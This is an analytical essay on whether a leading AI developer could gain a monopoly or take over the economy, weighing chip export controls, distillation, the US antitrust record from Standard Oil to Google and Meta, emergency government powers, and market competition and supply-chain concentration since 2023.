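The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch expects the gap between American and Chinese models to remain for at least two or three years, although Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

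Yet rivals with far less computing power have so far been only months behind. The amount of new AI computing power that companies install has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold shortage is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that copying and more efficient methods have made up for much of the shortage.

Leaders also hide more than they used to. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its motives. A rival could train on the final answers but not on most of the steps that led to them.

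Terms of use offer weaker protection. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. But this practice, known as distillation, is not in itself illegal, and a company can disguise it by spreading its questions over many accounts. American developers want more help from the government, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). Sequoia Capital expects stricter enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

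A leader can protect itself most fully by not releasing its best model, because rivals then cannot query it. Leading developers hold some models back, so the lag between public releases understates the real one. Suppose a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good model four months after the leader's release. The public lag is four months, but the real lag is seven, or less if the rival also waited before releasing its model.

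A leader that withheld its best model would have to fund its expansion by selling access to older models that rivals can already match, by raising money from investors, or by using the new model in its own businesses.

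## What antitrust action did to dominant firms

A developer that prevented copying would still have to deal with governments. The takeover argument depends on governments leaving a dominant company alone or acting too late. The US government has sued one dominant company after another since 1906, so it has rarely left them alone for good. But it has often acted late, and economists disagree about how much its lawsuits achieved.

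### What the law forbids

The main American law against monopolies is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. A company can legally hold a monopoly if it won its customers with a better or cheaper product. It breaks the law only if it gains or protects the monopoly by unfair means, such as paying shops not to stock a rival's goods.

A developer could therefore gain a frontier AI monopoly legally by building better AI than everyone else. Google similarly argues, in its appeal against a ruling that it illegally monopolised web search, that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). In Davidson's scenario, however, the company might also buy most of the world's AI computing power or sabotage its rivals, which would give prosecutors a much stronger case.

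If the government wins, the judge chooses a remedy. A structural remedy splits the company or makes it sell a business, while a behavioural remedy leaves it whole but restricts what it can do. Many cases end earlier in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the company accepts duties without a final judgment against it.

### The main cases

The table gives the time from the government's complaint to the remedy, or to the end of the case if there was no remedy. For the two break-ups, the time runs until the company actually split.

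| Company | Peak market share | Length of case | Outcome | Had its share already fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 90% of US oil refining | 1906–1911 (5 years) | Split into 34 companies | Yes, to about 65% |
| AT&T | About 85% of local telephone service | 1949–1956 (7 years) | Free patent licences and a ban on entering other industries | No |
| AT&T | 85% of local and long-distance service | 1974–1984 (9 years) | Separated from its local telephone companies | Very little |
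| IBM | About 70% of large computers | 1969–1982 (13 years) | Government dropped the case | Not much, but smaller computers were spreading |
| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems | 1998–2001 (3½ years) | Rules of conduct | No |
| Google (search) | About 90% of web searches | 2020–2025 (5 years) | Limits on contracts, and data sharing | Hardly, but AI chatbots were new rivals |
| Google (advertising) | About 90% of software that websites use to sell ads | 2023–2026 (3½ years) | Must work with rivals' products | Little sign of it |
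| Meta | Disputed | 2020–2025 (5 years) | Government lost | Yes, in the judge's view |

Antitrust break-ups are very rare. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that AT&T's was the only one to result from a Section 2 case against a monopolist in the previous hundred years.

### Markets that moved first

Sceptics argue that new technology and new competitors ended most of these monopolies before the courts acted. Standard Oil fits this account fairly well. Prospectors struck large amounts of oil in Texas in 1901, far from the company's pipelines, and newcomers such as Gulf and Texaco built their own refineries. Electric light was also replacing kerosene lamps, and kerosene had been the company's main product. Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen by about 25 percentage points before the Supreme Court ordered the break-up.

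The break-up also left ownership largely unchanged. Shareholders received shares in all the successor companies, so John D. Rockefeller, the founder, still had a stake in each of them. If an AI developer were split in the same way, a single owner might still control its output through stakes in the successor companies.

IBM's case supports the sceptics even more strongly. The Justice Department sued the company in January 1969, went to trial six years later and dropped the case in January 1982. By then, other companies had built large businesses in smaller computers, and Apple was selling personal computers. IBM continued to lead the market for large computers, but most computing moved to machines it did not dominate.

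In 1998 the US government accused Microsoft of crushing Netscape, whose web browser might have made the Windows operating system less important. A judge ordered a break-up in 2000, but an appeal court overturned the order a year later, although it agreed that Microsoft had protected its monopoly illegally. Under the settlement, Microsoft had to let PC makers install rival software and give competitors the technical information needed to make their programs work with Windows. By then Netscape had already lost most of its users. Windows stayed on most PCs, and Microsoft lost influence mainly because people began to spend their time on search engines and smartphones, where it was weak.

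An AI developer may be harder for a new technology to bypass in this way. IBM and Microsoft did not invent most of what replaced them. A developer whose AI did most of the world's research might invent the next important technology itself, and could then decide whether to sell it.

### Free patents for other industries

The two AT&T cases provide better evidence because economists can compare technologies that the remedies affected with similar ones that the remedies did not affect. AT&T owned the Bell System, which ran most American telephone services, made its own equipment and employed the scientists of Bell Laboratories. In 1949, the government accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the equipment market. In a 1956 consent decree, AT&T agreed to license all the Bell System's existing patents free of charge and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

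*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied how other inventors used those Bell patents. It compared how often later patents cited them with how often later patents cited closely matched patents owned by other companies.

In an earlier summary of their research, Watzinger and colleagues report that the decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Other companies' citations of these patents rose by 17% in the first five years, an increase of about 1,000. Young or small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The researchers estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money, though they call this a rough calculation.

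Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the government was trying to open. A competitor could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies refused to connect any telephone not made by Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer. Bell had no such control over customers in other industries. About 58% of its patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, including those on the transistor, the basic component of modern electronics. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said that the antitrust suit had helped start the independent semiconductor industry.

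A court could similarly order a leading AI developer to license its models or training methods. Companies in other industries might benefit greatly. But a rival developer would gain much less if the leader also controlled something else the rival needed, such as chips or access to customers.

The ban on entering other industries is more relevant to an economic takeover than the free licences. It kept Bell out of the semiconductor business that grew from its own invention. An AI developer under such a ban might become extremely profitable by selling AI, but it could not take over factories, banks and farms. It could still charge them very high prices, though, and so take much of their profit.

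### What happened after the Bell break-up

Free licences did not end Bell's dominance of telecommunications, and the government sued again in 1974. Bell was then the largest private employer in the United States, with a million workers. Watzinger and Schnitzer put its revenue at 1.7% of US GDP, compared with 1.3% for Apple's worldwide revenue in 2020.

Bell's main advantage over competitors was its control of the local telephone companies, since equipment makers and long-distance services could reach customers only through them. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up these companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984. They soon bought more equipment from other manufacturers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

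To measure the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer used the Patent Office's detailed classification of technologies. They counted a field as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it in the ten years before the lawsuit, and compared it with other fields in the same part of the classification:

effect = change in patents in Bell's fields − change in patents in similar fields

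Patenting in Bell's fields and the comparison fields followed nearly the same trend from 1970 until the break-up was announced. Over the following years, Bell's fields gained 19% more patents than the comparison fields, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 31%. That is 14.2 extra patents a year in each of 75 parts of the patent classification, or 1,065 a year in total, about 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

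Bell itself patented less after the break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents it would have filed otherwise by combining the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's earlier record. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a fall of 24%, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field. IBM makes up almost half of the estimate for total patents, and its own antitrust case ended on the day of Bell's settlement. If IBM patented more freely after that, the estimate overstates Bell's decline.

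Companies that had patented before produced 63% of the extra patents, and more than half came from companies already working on closely related technologies. The break-up helped so much partly because capable competitors already existed. In AI, the leading developers are only months apart, so a court order giving the leader's competitors fair access to customers or computing power might work quickly. The order would achieve much less if the leader had already driven those competitors out of business.

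A monopolist may also hold back its own inventions. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) reports that Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it from the public because they feared it would reduce demand for telephone calls. Finnish customers could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed much of the technology. An AI developer that protected its existing products in this way would grow more slowly than the takeover argument requires.

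The main doubt about the 19% figure is whether telecommunications would have grown rapidly in the 1980s anyway, as mobile phones and digital equipment improved. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the industry's research spending also rose sharply after the break-up, and that the effect was largest in the technologies most central to telecommunications. A boom in telephone technology could produce both results, but the timing makes the break-up a likely cause.

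They also found that patents in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% more than patents in similar technologies after the court-ordered breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. This evidence is weaker. Records from before 1910 rarely name the company that owned a patent, so they identified oil-related technologies from patents issued between 1931 and 1940. That method could favour technologies that happened to grow in the meantime. The spread of the car also sharply increased demand for petrol, independently of the breakup.

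### Smaller cases in local markets

Two break-ups are too few to show what antitrust enforcement usually does. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) compiles all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. It studies the effects of lawsuits over past misconduct, such as price fixing, and excludes attempts to block mergers.

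The researchers concentrated on local industries, whose customers cannot easily buy from another state. For example, they compared waste collection in Louisiana after a lawsuit there with waste collection in states without one. They also allowed for changes that affected a whole state or industry. If employment in Louisiana's waste industry rose by 8%, and the expected rise based on the same industry elsewhere was 2.6%, the estimated effect of the lawsuit would be about 5.4%.

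That 5.4% is their average result. Business formation rose by 4.1%, and the labour share, which they measured as payroll divided by sales, rose by 3.5%. Sales hardly changed, even though the industries employed more people. Babina and colleagues infer that the firms produced more and charged less. The gains lasted in the data, which followed the industries for an average of 25 years after a lawsuit.

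In a well-known 2003 paper cited by Babina and colleagues, Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston argued that economists lacked hard evidence that antitrust enforcement did any good. These results partly answer that complaint by providing good evidence for local markets. However, the Justice Department picks the cases it thinks are serious and winnable, so bringing more lawsuits might have smaller effects on average. Babina and colleagues also say that their study does not cover nationally dominant firms, because there is no suitable group to compare them with.

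### Whether scrutiny restrained the leaders

Defenders of antitrust reply to the sceptics that a lawsuit can matter long before a judge decides it, and even if the government loses. The legal scholar Tim Wu, for example, has argued that IBM behaved more cautiously while the government was suing it. IBM used to include software in the price of its computers, which left independent software companies with little to sell. In 1969, a few months after the lawsuit began, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software. When it launched a personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel, and let both companies sell to its competitors.

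By the same argument, the antitrust case against Microsoft left room for Google to grow. Google was founded in 1998, the year of the lawsuit, and most people reached it through Microsoft's browser on a Windows PC. Microsoft could have used that position to push its own search engine much harder, but it was under court supervision for most of the following decade.

If this is right, the sceptics have cause and effect partly backwards, because the competitors who overtook the old leaders could grow only while those leaders held back. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. IBM's hurry to launch its personal computer could by itself explain why it bought parts from others, and Microsoft may have been slow to see how valuable search would become. Babina and colleagues cannot measure this kind of deterrence either. They note that firms in other states may have stopped their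 misconduct after hearing of a lawsuit, in which case the true effect is larger than their estimate.

Fear of a court restrains a company only if the company expects the court to matter in the future. IBM and Microsoft planned to be in business, under the same government, for decades. An AI developer that expected to dominate the economy within a year would have much less reason to be careful.

### Google and Meta

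Courts have been reluctant to break up technology companies in recent cases. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026).

A year later, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments. He did ban exclusive contracts, including those for Google's AI app Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Vaheesan reports that Mehta left the payments alone partly because he thought AI had made Google's position less secure. So the judge accepted a version of the sceptics' argument while the new technology was still arriving. Vaheesan, who thinks Mehta was wrong, works for the Open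 Markets Institute, which supported the government in court.

Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had also broken the law in online advertising. Google required websites that used its advertising exchange, which many could not do without, to use its software for selling ads as well. In September 2026, she too refused to order a sale. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google must instead make its exchange work with rivals' software, share data and stop favouring itself in auctions. The department called the ruling a significant victory, but Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that it did not rule out appealing the refusal to break up the business.

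The case against Meta shows how delay can defeat the government altogether. In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. TikTok was not available in the United States when Facebook made either purchase. Meta says that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

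Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that the government has now lost all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, although trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come. Each of the three cases may continue. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to revive its case against Meta. Both sides have appealed in the Google search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

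The states that sued alongside the federal government say that unless the appeal court bans Google from paying to be the default, the company will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). An AI developer could likewise use the profits of an illegal monopoly to build data centres and factories, and a later order to change its contracts would not take those assets away.

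### Years in court and months of growth

The quickest of these cases took about three and a half years, and the typical one about five. In Davidson's calculation, a rival catches up with the company after nine months, long before any of these lawsuits would have ended.

The comparison is less one-sided if the developer grows more slowly. Suppose the government sues a developer that produces 1% of world output, and the developer's output then doubles every year relative to the rest of the world's.

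| Length of case | Similar case | Developer's share of world output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3½ years | Microsoft | 10% |
| 5 years | Google (search) | 24% |
| 7 years | AT&T, 1949–1956 | 56% |
| 9 years | AT&T, 1974–1984 | 84% |

An antitrust case as quick as Microsoft's would end before a takeover, but by then the developer would produce more than any country except the United States and China. If the developer's output doubled every month, it would pass half of world output before most judges had set a trial date.

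Relying on these figures also means assuming that the government sues early. Standard Oil had dominated refining for more than 20 years before the government sued it in 1906, and Google had led web search for well over a decade before the government sued it in 2020. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler argue that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. Their argument would be far stronger for an economy that doubled every year.

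Courts can act faster in an emergency. In October 1997, in an earlier dispute, the Justice Department asked a judge to stop Microsoft from requiring PC makers to take its browser along with Windows. The judge issued a temporary order within two months, but an appeals court reversed it about six months later. A temporary order against an AI developer could freeze a purchase or a contract during the decisive months, if the government already had the evidence to justify it.

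Merger control is faster still, because the authorities can review a large purchase before it happens. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up about two months later. An AI developer might therefore struggle to take over the economy by buying other companies. In Davidson's scenario, though, the developer builds most of its own factories, which merger control does not cover.

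### AI partnerships and chips

Competition authorities have started to look at AI before anyone has a lasting monopoly. In January 2024, the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, FTC staff reported that the three larger companies had gained financial and consultation rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud computing. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, but did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

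British regulators also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. They decided in March 2025 that the partnership had not given Microsoft enough control over OpenAI to qualify for a merger investigation.

These inquiries could make a takeover more or less likely. A partnership between a developer and a technology giant could make the two more powerful together than either is alone. But Amazon's and Google's money helped Anthropic become a serious rival to OpenAI. If regulators had blocked such deals at the start, fewer developers might have competed at the frontier.

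Regulators have investigated Nvidia too, because most AI developers depend on its chips. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law after buying Mellanox, a network equipment company. China and the United States are rivals in AI, so it's hard to know how much of the case is about competition law and how much is about politics. Either way, a company that wanted to dominate the world economy would need the consent of more than one government, or have to do without some very large markets.

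Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to Bell's local telephone lines. Three companies control two-thirds of it, according to Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). That is very concentrated, but a developer turned away by one of the three could try the other two, whereas a long-distance company that Bell refused to connect usually had no alternative. Schnitzer and Watzinger conclude that a break-up could help innovation today if a company uses a bottleneck like Bell's lines to exclude competitors who are ready to enter. The case for breaking up an AI company would be much stronger if one developer bought most of the world's computing power.

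### How a bust could help the largest companies

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if the AI boom ends as the American railway boom did, dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

The railway companies borrowed heavily to build more track than they could fill, and many of them went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined them. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track. In AI, companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have large profits from older businesses, whereas a developer that depends on investors might run out of money. Its competitors could then buy its data centres cheaply and hire its researchers.

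Antitrust law offers only limited protection in a crash. American authorities may allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise close, if no buyer less harmful to competition can be found. Each purchase might look reasonable on its own, even if the survivors ended up with most of the industry.

Some earlier busts helped new companies by leaving behind cheap infrastructure. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that AI lacks the conditions that spread those benefits widely, and that a bust could lead to consolidation instead. It identifies open-weight models as a possible exception, since others could still build on them even if their developers failed.

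A bust could more plausibly produce a frontier AI monopoly than an economic takeover. It would happen because AI had earned much less than investors expected, nearly the opposite of the explosive growth in Davidson's scenario. The survivor might have no close rival but little money to expand. The railways also ended up in seven groups rather than one. When Morgan and others tried to combine two of the largest lines in the north-west, the government sued in 1902 and won in the Supreme Court in 1904.

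### Faster forms of state power

Governments have other powers that work in days. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system, but Lawfare argues that one now exists in practice.

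This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI developer could grow too fast for any government to respond. The Commerce Department did not have to prove in court that Anthropic had a monopoly, or wait for an appeal. A developer building thousands of factories would be even easier to stop, since it would need land, permits, electricity and imported machines.

However, an order to withdraw a model from customers may not stop the developer from using it. The developer could still use the model to automate its research and run its own businesses, which officials would find harder to see. Officials would also need to recognise the danger within months and be willing to give up the growth and tax revenue the company promised.

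Governments have sometimes preferred to keep a dominant company strong. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that the Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed the official in charge of the AT&T case to settle it. After the break-up, foreign companies gained American customers, and the US trade balance in telecommunications equipment went from a $1.1 billion surplus in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988. An American government that feared falling behind China might accept a domestic AI monopoly to avoid similarly losing ground to foreign competitors.

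Emergency powers can also reduce competition. If officials decide which models companies may sell, a developer on good terms with them could gain months on its rivals. That would be closer to Carvalho's scenario, in which AI companies grow with the state's help. Powers that could stop a takeover could therefore also make one more likely, and much would depend on whether courts and legislators could overrule the officials who used them.

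## How the AI market has developed since 2023

If AI developers compete hard enough, governments may never need to use such powers against a monopoly. In 2023, informed people disagreed about how much competition there would be, and we can now check their forecasts against about three years of results.

### Forecasts from 2023

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra circulated a paper predicting that the market for the most capable AI models would tend towards concentration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model. A large developer can spread the cost of training over more customers and kinds of work than a small one. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a later draft, reports that the cost of training the leading models was doubling every six months. Newcomers also had trouble getting data because 79% of major US news sites had blocked the programs OpenAI used to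 collect web pages. Korinek and Vipra warned that one or two providers might come to control much of the economy.

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained documents showing that Anthropic was seeking as much as $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion in 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. The company predicted in its pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, expressed a similar view of new technologies in an internal email, writing that the first company with a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", VentureBeat reported.

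A Google engineer argued almost the opposite that month, in an internal memo that soon leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* after checking that it was genuine, though they disagreed with it. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Daniel (2023) names the engineer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

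Sernau expected free models to overtake those of Google and OpenAI, partly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust an existing model. A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers. For each table it adjusts, LoRA trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that might mean training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Sernau estimated that an adjustment cost about $100. Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, university researchers had used the model to build a chatbot for $300 that seemed about as good as Google's. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was nearly as good.

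### How often the leader changed

OpenAI soon lost its clear lead. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. They described competition as fierce but thought the market might still concentrate later.

They used a ranking in which people see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The difference in two models' scores gives the chance that users will prefer the first:

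chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer the new OpenAI model's answer to one from the original GPT-4, which scored 1,186, about 71% of the time. OpenAI had improved a great deal in 20 months but was not far ahead of its rivals.

The table shows which company led at several dates. The rankings from 2024 come from users' votes, and those from 2026 come from Epoch AI's index of test scores.

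| Date | Company with the best public model |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Anthropic, briefly |
| Early August 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| November 2024 | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, by less than the margin of error |
| November 2026 | Anthropic |

A newcomer with enough money could also reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had the model that would rank third in November 2024.

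Anthropic's forecast has therefore failed so far if it meant that one company would become impossible to catch. It may still prove right about the leaders as a group, since the same three companies hold every place in the table. The forecast was also about the models that come after those of 2025–26, which developers have only begun to release.

### Revenue and losses

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was worth $3 billion in 2023. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's revenue alone rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times the 2023 estimate for the whole market. The revenue figures come from the company's filing to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

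Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes about $72.4 billion of it to fair-value charges. These record changes in the estimated value of what a company owns or owes, so they use no cash and have little to do with the cost of running the business. Without them, Anthropic lost about $8.3 billion, or 51 cents for each dollar of revenue.

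Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investment-research firm, gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Sacra estimates that by the end of October, annualized revenue had reached $80 billion.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's reported revenue was about 70% higher, but the two companies are much closer in size than that because they count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a partner, such as a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI does not. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's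 annualized revenue this autumn would have been about $70 billion instead of $50 billion, judging by Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy. Even if all $80 billion were profit, it would have to grow 16-fold to reach the windfall threshold of $1.28 trillion. But revenue is growing remarkably fast. If it kept rising by 47% a quarter, it would pass $1.28 trillion a year in about two years and $64 trillion, half of today's gross world product, in about four and a half. This extrapolation is a poor forecast, because the growth rate has already fallen by two-thirds in a single quarter. Revenue also overstates a developer's share of output, since much of it goes to suppliers of computing power.

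Anthropic has large and growing spending commitments, which lead Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to attach a "$441 billion asterisk" to its results. That sum is about five and a half years of revenue at October's rate. Before the filing, Fortune reported projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. In Davidson's scenario, a company would have to put its revenue into factories and robots, which a developer with such large commitments can't freely do.

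If Anthropic became dominant, its seven founders could control it. Rijo reports that they will keep 50.1% of the votes after the sale of shares.

### Falling prices and easy switching

Competition quickly lowered the price of AI. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, equivalent to halving it every five and a half months. The newer models were also better, so the price of matching the original GPT-4's ability must have fallen even further.

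By late 2024, leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If two firms sell the same product, each can win every customer by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls until it just covers the cost of one more unit. Neither then earns anything towards the fixed cost of training. This competition can't last unless investors keep paying for the training, and it may end with fewer firms.

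Business customers have moved between developers quickly. In spring 2026, 34.4% of the companies in an index by the financial technology firm Ramp were paying for Anthropic's products, up from 9% in May 2025, and 32.3% were paying for OpenAI's. The index covers only Ramp's clients, who may not be typical. The two figures overlap because one company can pay both developers.

Even the developers' closest partners use several suppliers. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and once had special access to its models, but by April 2026 one account described their relationship as "transactional, not exclusive". OpenAI now also sells its models through the cloud of Google, one of its main rivals.

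Switching developers may become harder as customers give AI more to do. Replacing a chatbot that answers employees' questions takes little effort, but it would take much more to replace an agent that has spent months learning a company's procedures and has access to its records. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators working on weeks-long assignments. If those agents are hard to replace, customers could face the hold-up problem that Carvalho describes, though a company that used two developers from the start would be better protected.

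### Chips, cloud, models and applications

An AI developer depends on a chain of other industries, some of which have far less competition than AI itself. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along this chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
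|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | At least 7,400 | At most 1.4 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, so that row shows the minimum implied by Nvidia's 86% share. Nvidia's profits have so far been much larger than those of any independent AI developer.

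A monopoly supplier can hurt its customers by raising prices or by refusing to sell. To see how much a higher price matters, Akimitsu uses a standard result for small changes:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If chips make up half the cost of running a model, a 20% rise in their price raises that cost by about 10%. The metal gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely change the cost of the chip, but manufacturers need it. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. An AI developer that tried to take over the economy would therefore face suppliers and governments that can stop its expansion.

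Cloud computing is less concentrated. Its largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing power to AI developers, own stakes in some of them, and build their own models. Their stakes and rental income give them reasons to keep several developers in business, but they could favour their own models when computing power runs short.

Applications are the products that people and companies use, such as coding tools and customer-service systems. Many firms build them on top of other companies' models. IBM, for example, puts OpenAI's models into the software its consultants use. But model developers increasingly sell applications themselves. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compete with coding tools whose makers pay to use their models. Korinek and Vipra see such vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers, as a risk to competition. A developer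 could charge rival toolmakers more for its model than it charges its own product team. Toolmakers can switch models while several good ones are for sale, but they might have to accept the higher price if there were only one.

### What the concentration indices leave out

Akimitsu's figure for models suggests an open market with almost nine equal competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the size of Anthropic and OpenAI. They are hard to reconcile because the figure measures use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models. Its customers probably switch models more than most, and large companies often buy directly from developers. On 20 July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one service.

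A developer's share of use can also differ greatly from its share of revenue. Suppose ten developers each handle 10% of all requests, but two of them charge ten times as much as the others. The index is 1,000 if it is based on use. It rises to about 2,650 if it is based on revenue, because the two expensive developers each receive 36% of the total, and this is well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. The leading developers charge much more than the makers of cheap open-weight models, so an index based on revenue would probably be higher than Akimitsu's.

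Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched for public documents about 36 model providers. They used an AI model to extract relationships such as investments, partnerships and supply agreements from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 of the results by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check most of the other five because the source was no longer available.

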